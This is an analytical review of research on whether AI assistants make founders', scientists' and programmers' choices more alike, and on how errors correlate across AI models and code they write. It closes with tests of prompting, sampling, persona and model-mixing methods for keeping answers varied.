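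Both results could be correct, because tags describe an idea only loosely. Two founders might launch nearly identical apps for summarizing contracts but tag them differently, one with law and AI and the other with writing and productivity. Tag combinations would also become rarer if Product Hunt introduced new tags or founders added more of them to each launch. The 4% figure is a difference between solo founders and teams, all of whom could use ChatGPT, so it does not measure AI's effect on founders in general.

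Many of the new launches were brief experiments. The share of solo founders' products that received no update within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%. The variety of launches could therefore have increased without a similar increase in the variety of products people kept using. Short-lived launches may still be useful, because in the models of collective search, a failed test helps everyone who sees the result.

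### A rush into AI products

Founders may also launch similar products because AI has created a new market, whether or not they asked an AI model for ideas. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that startup formation was 20% higher in industries where generative AI could do more of the work than in those where it could do less. A growing share of these startups offered new AI products or services.

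A rush to launch AI products could account for the whole fall in Cheng and Gao's data. As an invented example, suppose 26% of ordinary products and 6% of AI products are distinctive, and neither figure changes. If AI products grow from 5% to half of all launches, the share of all launches that are distinctive falls from 25% to 16%. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving out AI products and recalculating the share, but the review mentions no such check.

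Categories where AI could help with ideas changed more, which is some evidence that AI advice had an effect. But those may also be the categories where it is easiest to build a product around a language model. For example, a language model can both suggest ideas for writing tools and power them.

Comparing founders who used AI with founders who did not would be more informative. Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of people who started businesses in 2024 had used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Many founders in the years after ChatGPT's release therefore did not use generative AI, and researchers could use their ideas to measure how much the market had changed for everyone.

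New products are also built in similar ways. *The Average Launch* (2026), by StackScope, a company that sells data on product launches, covers 18,465 launches by independent developers in August 2026. For ten of the twelve kinds of software tool it tracks, the same tool was the most common in all 16 product categories. StackScope also averaged 28,760 screenshots of launch pages and found the same layout in every category, with a logo at the top left, a button at the top right and a centered headline. Averaging blurs whatever varies, so the pages may differ more than the composite images suggest. Data from a single month also can't show whether launches were less alike before AI assistants spread.

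### Strategy and organization

There is even less field evidence on how companies compete and organize themselves. No study appears to have measured whether companies' strategies became more alike after AI assistants spread, or whether the models' shared preferences in either-or business decisions affected what companies did. The available studies measure related changes.

Some studies concern the size and structure of new firms. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found that American startups whose work was more exposed to generative AI cut jobs within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly junior and implementation roles. In China, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, found that new firms in areas with strong AI capabilities had fewer shareholders and that more of their founders were new to starting firms. Neither result shows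 that firms became more alike. If startups with 4, 8 and 12 employees each cut two jobs, they all shrink but still differ in size by the same amounts.

Two field experiments in Lu and colleagues' review come closer to measuring the effect of advice. In one, by Otis and colleagues, AI advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well, but revenue and profit fell among those who were doing badly. The struggling entrepreneurs were more likely to follow generic recommendations, while the successful ones more often acted on advice specific to their business. If this pattern is common, AI advice may make struggling businesses more like one another than successful ones are, without helping them.

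The other experiment, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, asked professionals to develop new products. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed solutions that balanced the two. Individuals using AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it, so proposals could improve even as this difference between departments disappeared. The result does not show whether people proposed the same products.

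Similarity can also hurt a company that needs to stand out. Impink and Langburd Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, warn that widespread use of AI may reduce the differences between companies. In their matched sample of software startups, those using generative AI in open product development raised about 15% less funding, especially in competitive markets with many similar adopters. Startups that aimed at broad markets and adopted AI early raised roughly 30% more. This pattern would be expected if an advantage disappears once competitors have the same tools. But developing a product in the open also shows competitors how to copy it, and the study measured funding rather than similarity.

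### Scientists who use AI as a research method

The best-known evidence that AI narrows science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Hao, Xu and colleagues studied papers in which scientists used AI to do research, for example by training a neural network to find patterns in data, rather than to get advice. Most of the study covers the decades before chatbots.

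The researchers collected 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize AI papers from their titles and abstracts, and checked a sample of its decisions against experts' labels. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and drew batches of papers. They then calculated each batch's "knowledge extent", roughly the diameter of the region its embeddings cover. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

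The comparison does not establish Hao and colleagues' claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Suppose 100 laboratories study 100 different topics, and only 20 of them have enough data for AI to be useful. If those 20 adopt AI and nobody changes topic, the AI papers will cover a narrower range than the others, even though science still covers all 100 topics. Papers that share any specialized method might look narrow for the same reason.

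The effect on science as a whole also depends on what share of papers are AI papers. Suppose they made up a tenth of all papers, were 4.63% less varied among themselves, and differed from other papers as much as other papers differ from one another. By the earlier formula for partial adoption, the average distance between papers across all of science would fall by less than 0.05%. Science would narrow much more if AI drew researchers away from topics with little data, as Hao and colleagues fear. A study that followed the same scientists before and after they adopted AI could test this.

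Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common on topics with plentiful data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relationship with AI use. This suggests that the narrowing of research topics has little to do with advice. A biologist may train a neural network on cell images because the images exist, without any model having suggested the subject. Collecting data on neglected topics might reduce this kind of narrowing, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from recommending the same question to everyone.

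Scientists have strong incentives to adopt AI methods. Those who used them published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, though some of the difference probably comes from which scientists chose to use AI.

Hao and colleagues also examined the later papers that cite each study. Papers citing the same AI study cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI study. More generally, among pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were much more alike than the closest pairs that did. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that people were doing overlapping work without knowing about one another. But part of the difference may be due to chance, because their sample contained about ten times as many pairs that did not cite each other, and a larger set is more likely to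 contain extremely close pairs.

Individual papers can be original even when the group as a whole is narrow. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty, though this depended on how scientists used it.

### The topics of papers before and after ChatGPT

A scientist who asks a chatbot which question to study may not mention it in the paper, and Hao and colleagues would then count the paper as one without AI. Looking at all papers avoids this problem. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines.

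They described each paper by the share of its terminology that each term accounts for, then measured how far apart two papers were with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the two papers' lists of shares and *M* is the average of the two lists, the distance is

√[½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*)],

where each sum runs over all the terms. The distance is 0 for papers that use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 for papers with no terms in common. If half of one paper's terminology is "protein" and half is "membrane", while another's is half "protein" and half "vaccine", the distance is √0.5, or 0.71. Topic diversity is the average distance between randomly drawn papers, which Bekkerman and colleagues estimated from 100,000 pairs per discipline and year.

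They tested whether the trend changed when ChatGPT appeared, as Burtch did in the study of programming contests. The table gives the yearly change in topic diversity, in thousandths.

| Discipline | Up to 2022 | After 2022 | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 | 0.009 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 | 0.013 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 | 0.242 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 | 0.031 |
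| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 | 0.358 |

Bekkerman and colleagues tested five disciplines, so they required a *p*-value below 0.01. Only the result for computer science met that standard. Papers in that field were still becoming more alike, but more slowly than before. Diversity in mathematics and physics barely changed throughout.

These changes look tiny partly because two random papers share very little terminology, which keeps the distance close to 1. If two papers share a fraction *s* of their terminology and nothing else, the distance is √(1 − *s*), so a typical distance of 0.98 means an overlap of about 4%. Topic diversity in computer science fell by 0.016 over the decade. A fall of that size, from 0.98 to 0.964, would raise the overlap substantially, from about 4% to about 7%.

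Most of that decline came before ChatGPT, and Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. "Language model" rose from the 970th most common term in computer science papers in 2015 to the 28th in 2025. Computer scientists converged on AI as a subject, but they could have done so without advice from AI models.

The results for health and life sciences depend on whether the analysis includes standard wording. When Bekkerman and colleagues compared all the words in the papers, diversity fell significantly faster after 2022 in both disciplines. But journals had increasingly added the same statements about licenses, ethics, data and authors' roles, so papers on unrelated diseases came to share more text. The table shows the results after the researchers removed 105 common phrases of this kind. These included "statistical analysis" and "experimental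 design", so removing them may also have hidden some real convergence in methods.

Even with the filter, the estimated decline in health sciences was more than three times as fast after 2022 as before. One analysis favored a faster decline by about 7 to 1, but this evidence nearly vanished without the data for 2025. When the change in trend was set at 2023 instead of 2022, the difference was significant (*p* = 0.002). Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to the delay before biomedical research appears in print. Any effect of ChatGPT on the choice of topics would have the same delay, so their explanation does not rule out such an effect. Standard wording that remained after filtering could also produce the pattern.

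For life sciences, the data cannot rule out an extra fall of 0.0044 by 2025. Starting from 0.98, that would raise the overlap between two papers from 4.0% to 4.8%. The title's "not yet" is appropriate given this uncertainty. The study also had only three years of data after ChatGPT's release, and most of the papers it analyzed predate AI agents that can propose and carry out whole studies.

After 2022, scientists used 796 of 14,484 common English words significantly more often. "Delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and then dropped sharply. Scientists were evidently using language models to write, but we can't tell from their vocabulary whether they also used them to choose topics. If most used them only for wording, their prose would change while their research questions stayed varied.

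### Fashion, growth and funding

These studies rely on three kinds of comparison, and each leaves room for explanations other than AI advice.

| Comparison | Examples | What could imitate an effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after ChatGPT | Cheng and Gao; Bekkerman and colleagues | Anything else that changed at about the same time |
| Users and non-users | Hao and colleagues; Impink and Langburd Wright | Differences in who uses AI and on which problems |
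| More and less exposed fields | Bena and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | Trends that reach the exposed fields first |

The effects of fashion are especially hard to separate from those of AI advice because the most fashionable subject of recent years was AI itself. A founder who reads about chatbots every day may decide to build one and then ask a chatbot for help. Comparing fields rules out the effects of changes that affect everybody equally, but not the effects of enthusiasm that is strongest where AI is most useful. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cao and Bhatia, compares Product Hunt categories with high and low use of AI. A similar comparison of the distinctiveness of launches would still have to separate products made with AI from products that sell AI.

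Cai and colleagues found no comparable surge in new firms in Chinese areas that were strong in other kinds of innovation, where AI should have had little influence. This makes a general boom in innovative places a less likely explanation, though a boom specific to AI remains possible.

Growth in output can lower the share of distinctive launches, as the earlier calculation shows. The average distance between papers depends on which subjects grow, not directly on the number of papers. In Bekkerman and colleagues' data, the number of computer science papers from Asia rose by about 1,000 a year before ChatGPT and about 4,500 a year afterward. If many of the additional papers concern language models, two randomly chosen papers will be more alike on average, even if every established researcher keeps working on the same subject.

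Funding can have a similar effect. Suppose a field's projects are spread equally over 100 topics, so two random projects have a 1% chance of sharing a topic. If a new grant program draws a fifth of all projects, taken evenly from every topic, into a single topic, that chance rises to about 5%. Even if every applicant used a chatbot to write their proposal, the grant money would have caused the convergence. Hao and colleagues found that funding priority was unrelated to AI use, but they studied AI as a research method, so their finding does not settle this question for chatbots. Researchers could hold the funder's priorities constant by comparing proposals written with and without AI for the same grant program.

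Of the five disciplines Bekkerman and colleagues studied, computer science papers show the most signs of language model use in their vocabulary, and mathematics papers the fewest. If using the models narrowed the choice of topics, the decline in topic diversity should have sped up most in computer science, but it slowed down there. This rough comparison counts against a large effect by 2025. It is not decisive, because the earlier boom in deep learning may have been leveling off at the same time, which could have hidden a smaller effect of AI advice.

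## Reliability gains and shared failures

If AI advice leads many people to the same tools, they may benefit. When thousands of projects use a library, their developers find its worst bugs, fill gaps in its documentation and answer one another's questions. But any fault they miss reaches all those projects, possibly at the same time.

### How reliable the popular choices are

The libraries that models recommend mostly look dependable. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested six models from 2024 on 112 Python questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. The models' programs used 87 libraries, of which 36 come with Python and 47 are separate packages. The packages had a median age of almost eight years, a median of 1,140 dependent projects, and a median score of 23 out of 30 on SourceRank, a rating of quality and upkeep.

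An automatic lookup failed for the other four libraries (4.6%), mostly because a library's name in code can differ from the name needed to install it. A program that imports "cv2", for example, needs a package called "opencv-python". The models explained this kind of difference in only 5 of 24 cases.

Age and popularity are only indirect signs of reliability, and Latendresse and colleagues did not test whether less popular libraries would have worked less well. They also counted each library once, no matter how often the models used it, so the typical recommendation was probably for a library even more popular than these medians suggest.

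Well-known packages also avoid a danger specific to AI advice. Models sometimes invent a package name, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. Latendresse and colleagues found no invented packages in their data.

Popular tools could also be safer because models are better at using them. Gu and colleagues found that models solve far more puzzles in popular programming languages than in rare ones. However, popularity makes much less difference among Python libraries that do the same job. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, six models wrote 25,500 programs using 170 libraries, and the researchers scored each program's quality from 0 to 100. The more popular library scored higher in only 57% of 188 pairs of competing libraries.

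Only 11% of the comparisons showed a substantial difference. In 86% of pairs of libraries, the one that scored higher with one model scored lower with another. The study's largest quality gap, 84%, comes from one pair of programs, which scored 48.8 and 90.3. When the researchers repeated the same request, the gap was at most about 20%.

These scores are also an imperfect guide to reliability. The researchers had another AI model judge whether the programs were correct, efficient and robust, rather than running tests. The maintainability score came from a formula that favors short, simple code. Claude Sonnet 4 came last overall partly because it added many error checks, which made its programs longer. A team has good reason to prefer a mature library, but it can't assume that its assistant will write the best code with the most popular library.

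### Separate faults and shared faults

Suppose 1,000 projects each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. On average ten will fail, whether the faults are independent or all come from one shared component. If the faults are independent, the number of failures will nearly always be fairly close to ten, and it will exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the risk comes from one component, there is a 99% chance that nothing fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail.

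Each project faces the same risk whether failures happen separately or together. If every failure does the same amount of harm, the expected total harm is also the same. But the harm from one failure can depend on how many others happen alongside it. When ten hospitals lose their records systems, other hospitals can take their patients, which is impossible if every hospital loses its system at once.

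Suppose the damage grows with the square of the number of failures. Independent faults then cause an average damage of about 110 (the variance of 9.9 plus the square of the average, 100). A fully shared fault causes an average of 10,000 (1% of 1,000²), about 91 times as much. A shared component would therefore have to fail about 1/91 as often as the separate ones to do no more harm on average. If the damage is simply proportional to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability is enough to make the shared component less harmful on average.

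Engineers sometimes protect against faults by running several programs for the same job and taking the majority's answer. If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of inputs. If the programs contain identical faults, the vote fails on 10% of inputs, so the two extra programs have achieved nothing. In an intermediate case, all three programs share a fault that affects 5% of inputs, and independent faults account for the rest of each program's 10%. The vote then fails on 5.8% of inputs, and adding more programs with the same shared fault can never bring that below 5%.

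### An experiment with 27 programmers

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. Related systems already compared the outputs of two separately written programs. One controlled the flaps on an Airbus airliner, and another controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, turning them red if the programs disagreed. Such a comparison cannot detect an error when both programs give the same wrong answer.

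Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs passed all of the million tests, and even the worst passed 99% of them.

Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

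About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain the overlap.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently could exaggerate the method's reliability, but it did not call the method useless.

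### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 screening tests and were then run on a million more. The table compares how often two or more programs failed on the same input with how often that would happen if their failures were independent.

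| Programs | Number of programs | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, all languages | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| AI agents, Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| AI agents, Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The number 419 appears in the results for all three languages because nearly all the shared failures came from one mistake, which affected the same 419 inputs each time. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

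For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2 centered at (2, 0). The circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. A program that calculates only the larger circle will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.2.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on 131. 56% of single programs never failed, compared with 68% of groups. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful.

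But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other programs averaged 173 failures, and voting among them would have reduced that only to about 125.

Voting could do little to correct the shared mistake. Ron and colleagues' totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs contained it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 include at least two of those 18 programs and so fail on the 419 inputs. That gives an average of 131 failures per group (5,406 × 419 / 17,296), so this one mistake accounts for practically all the failures that remained after voting.

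The experiment covered only one task, whose specification has been public for decades, so some models may have trained on it or on programs written for it. Each combination of model, agent system and language produced only one program, so a second set might contain different mistakes.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 contest problems, with three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

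They then checked whether pairs of imperfect programs failed the same tests. If two programs each fail 4 of 10 tests independently, they should share 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, 72% did.

The calculation treats all tests as equally hard. If some tests are hard for every program, failures will overlap even when the programmers or models made unrelated mistakes. This matters for explaining the overlap, but as Knight and Leveson observed, the reason programs fail together makes no difference to a user who relies on their vote.

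In this study too, voting gave a modest benefit. A single program passed all its tests 88% of the time, a vote among three programs did so 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues estimated that five-program votes achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Using several languages helped less than using several models, and changing the style of prompt made little difference.

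No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. A team with good tests may therefore do better by finding the most reliable model for its work than by combining several. The study left out the largest models of its time, and results may differ for current models.

Programs could also share a mistake without failing the same tests. The researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring where the values were. Counting only programs that fail exactly the same tests would miss this.

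### Whether unclear specifications are to blame

People may make the same mistakes because they work from the same unclear instructions. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis gives limited support for this. The most common mistake was geometrical, and the requirement that three points fit inside a circle is fairly clear.

They did find an ambiguity in two of the task's 15 conditions, which did not say whether to compare an angle or the rest of the full turn. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. This affected programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but far fewer programs failed these two conditions than failed the ones about circles.

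Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and they did not think the specification caused the shared faults they found. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because their instructions are precise, and the programs still failed together. Clear instructions are evidently not enough to make failures independent.

Unclear instructions may still make the overlap worse. According to Shape of Code, people often raise this possibility, but there are no known published studies of it. Researchers could test it by having several people write separate specifications for the same task and comparing the resulting faults with those from a single specification.

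Requests to an assistant are usually much vaguer than these specifications. A developer who asks for a login page may not say what should happen after ten wrong passwords. If a model fills that gap the same way for everyone, one bad assumption can spread to projects whose developers never read the same specification.

### Mistakes that different models share

Consulting a second assistant may not reveal the first one's mistake, because both may make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a collection of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

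Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people often choose the same ones. But the study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two models that both gave the correct answer would then be counted as sharing an error.

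Nogueira and colleagues found that in code, by contrast, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The strongest models avoided simple mistakes that several weaker ones shared, such as using a slow method that timed out on large inputs. The two studies also measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when leading models judged pairs of answers, their errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and openly available ones was only 0.07. An openly available model may therefore give a more independent second opinion, though a less accurate model could also outvote a better one.

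Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together than comparing their makers. They used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' answers to the same prompts share patterns, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Among 38 models, pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than groups of equally capable models chosen without it.

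How often each pair of models fails together does not determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions. The table shows two possible cases, listing which models get each question wrong.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

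In both cases, each model misses two questions and each pair of models misses one together, so comparing the models two at a time gives the same results. In the first case, however, all the models miss the same question. In the second, at least one model gets each question right, but if the models that are wrong give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong on three of the four questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model failed. In one test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. In another, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems. The counts are small, so the true rates are uncertain, but no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those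 problems.

The form of the question also mattered. On a set of 79 science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong when the models could choose from a list of answers. Without the list, there were ten that every model got wrong. With dozens of models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, which may hide questions that none of them can answer unaided. Requests for code or business advice rarely come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all assistants fail on the same request.

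Combining models' answers can also give a wrong result when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote probably did worse than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones, as Chen found in other tests.

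Forecasts appear to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the earlier formula for averaging estimates with shared errors, averaging three such forecasts is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research. Correlations also depend on the questions asked, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely makes an error in the same direction. A fair comparison would therefore put the same questions to people and models.

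### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty update to security software from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The Guardian reported that the outage hit transportation, police and hospital systems in the United States. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. A component used on a small share of computers can still cause widespread disruption if many essential services depend on it.

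The outage shows the harm that can come from a monoculture, in which many users depend on the same component. AI advice did not cause the outage, and neither did an obviously bad choice. An organization can have good reasons to buy established security software and still find that everyone it depends on has bought the same product.

### When a shared component is safer

A shared component has a large advantage when a fault is rare and affects users at different times. Suppose a fault causes one failure in every million uses, and 1,000 projects each use the component 1,000 times a day. A single project would wait an average of 1,000 days for its first failure, but the projects together would see one after about a day. If the maintainers then took ten days to repair the fault and everyone installed the repair immediately, the projects would have about 11 failures in total.

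If each project had its own component with a similar fault, each would have to fail at least once before its developers found the fault. There would be at least 1,000 failures over several years and 1,000 separate repairs. Sharing a component is much safer here, even though every user has the same fault, because everyone else can learn about it from the first few failures.

The advantage depends on people reporting failures and installing fixes. It also disappears if something triggers the fault everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. The company withdrew the update in less than two hours, but many affected computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Releasing an update first to a small share of users restores some of the early warning.

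Shared components can also help attackers, who can use a flaw in one popular library against many projects before their developers install a fix. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* warns that greater dependence on a few libraries would make such attacks more damaging. A popular library may also have more people looking for flaws to fix, so both attackers and defenders can find them sooner.

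For most routine work, such as reading dates or storing customer records, a mature shared component is probably still the safer choice. The case is weaker where failures become much more harmful when they happen together, as with hospitals that must take one another's patients. It is weaker still if the component's main attraction is its popularity, since sharing then adds to the risk of joint failure without making each project much more reliable. (A group in which nobody tries alternatives may also miss better ones, however reliable the convention is.)

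Custom code does not necessarily avoid the problem. Coding agents sometimes write their own login system or cache instead of installing one, but Ron and colleagues found that separate programs can contain the same mistake. If 18 teams each used one of the programs with the faulty circle calculation, they would all have the same fault, and with no common maintainer, each team would have to find and repair it alone. A popular library with that fault would affect more projects at first, but one correction could reach them all.

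## Trials of ways to keep solutions varied

People may want AI-assisted solutions to stay varied when it would be harmful for many of them to share a fault or for alternatives to go untried. Researchers have tested remedies that change a model's answers, others that change how a person works with the model, and one that coordinates suggestions across a group.

The most successful remedies gave users different starting points or left more of the work to them. If everyone uses the same instruction to be original, they may all end up with the same new answer. Most remedies also lower quality, require more effort or both, often for someone other than the person who benefits.

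### Asking for a less obvious answer

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to avoid the obvious answer. Neely (2026) reports in *When every AI model gives the same advice* that Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions, using 65 models that 30 companies had developed. When the question was which book would change the user's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* in 73% of answers. Asked what to study, they named computer science in 90%. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models all gave the same second answer.

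Neely gives no figure for the second answers, so "everyone" may be an exaggeration. But the result is plausible if models rank the options the same way. Suppose 73% of answers name one book, 20% name another, and the remaining 7% all differ. If every user rules out the first book and the other answers keep their relative shares, the second book gets 20/27 of the answers, or 74%.

| Users who ask for a less obvious answer | Chance that two users get the same book |
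|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Half | 35% |
| All | 55% |

The instruction therefore adds variety while only some people use it, and almost none once everybody does. (The 20% and 7% are invented.)

Collier found that specific details about the user's situation did change the answers, as did a random number to choose with. Both can differ from one user to the next, whereas the instruction to avoid the obvious is the same for everyone.

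### Choosing at random from a list

A user can ask for ten options and pick one at random. Even if every user receives the same ten, two users will pick the same option only 10% of the time. The drawback is that the user gets an average option from the list instead of the best one.

Asking for a probability with each option can reduce this drawback, because the user can then draw the more likely options more often. Suppose a model recommends PostgreSQL 90% of the time when a user asks for one database. When the user asks for five with probabilities, it gives PostgreSQL 50% and the others 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Two users who each draw from this list using those probabilities would get the same database about a third of the time, compared with at least 81% when each asks for only one.

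But if both users take the top option on the list, they always end up with the same database. A list shows each person more options, but it makes the group's choices more varied only if people pick different options. The model also generates the probabilities as part of its answer, and they may have little to do with how often each database would suit the project.

### More random or less typical text

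Developers can also make the model itself more random by raising its temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tools have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 79%, 17% and 4%, so the model still picks the first tool most of the time. The higher temperature also applies where only one word is correct, such as the name of a function in a program, so it can add errors as well as variety.

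Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, found that raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 made answers more erratic but did not consistently move them further from the typical answer. They developed a method that compares a larger model with a smaller one and lowers the scores of words that both rate as likely. It also penalizes phrases that recur across 12 sample answers and excludes words that the larger model rates as very unlikely. Without such safeguards, the text became incoherent.

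On creative prompts, the method increased the average distance between an answer and the center of the model's usual answers by 85%, from 0.27 to 0.50. But the average distance between two answers increased by only 23%, from 0.40 to 0.49. If everybody used the method, collective diversity would depend on the smaller increase, because it measures how much the answers differ from one another.

The new answers also matched the request less closely. Across creative, technical and brainstorming prompts, the similarity between prompt and answer fell from 0.56 to 0.48 at the same setting. Khan and Wester acknowledge that their distance measure cannot distinguish new ideas from new ways of expressing old ones. Penalizing stock phrases removed many clichés but hardly changed the distance, so an answer can avoid clichés and still make the usual recommendation.

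Another option is to reward a model during training for giving answers that differ from one another. Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies that do this. People who asked the same question would get a wider range of answers without having to do anything extra. The reward would also have to depend on quality, since some of the variety that tuning removes is mistakes. And if variety were measured only by embedding distance, a model could get some of the reward by rewording the same idea.

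### Personas and mixtures of models

Different people know different things, whereas repeated answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge. *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) identifies this shared knowledge as one barrier to variety and fixation as another, according to *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

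Personas are an attempt to imitate the missing differences between people. In some of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the system randomly chose a model for each answer and prompted it to approach the task from the perspective of a randomly chosen persona, such as a crime novel enthusiast living in Washington, D.C.

In the check described earlier, in which three people sorted sets of 20 hypotheses by idea, mixing models and personas restored nearly all the lost variety.

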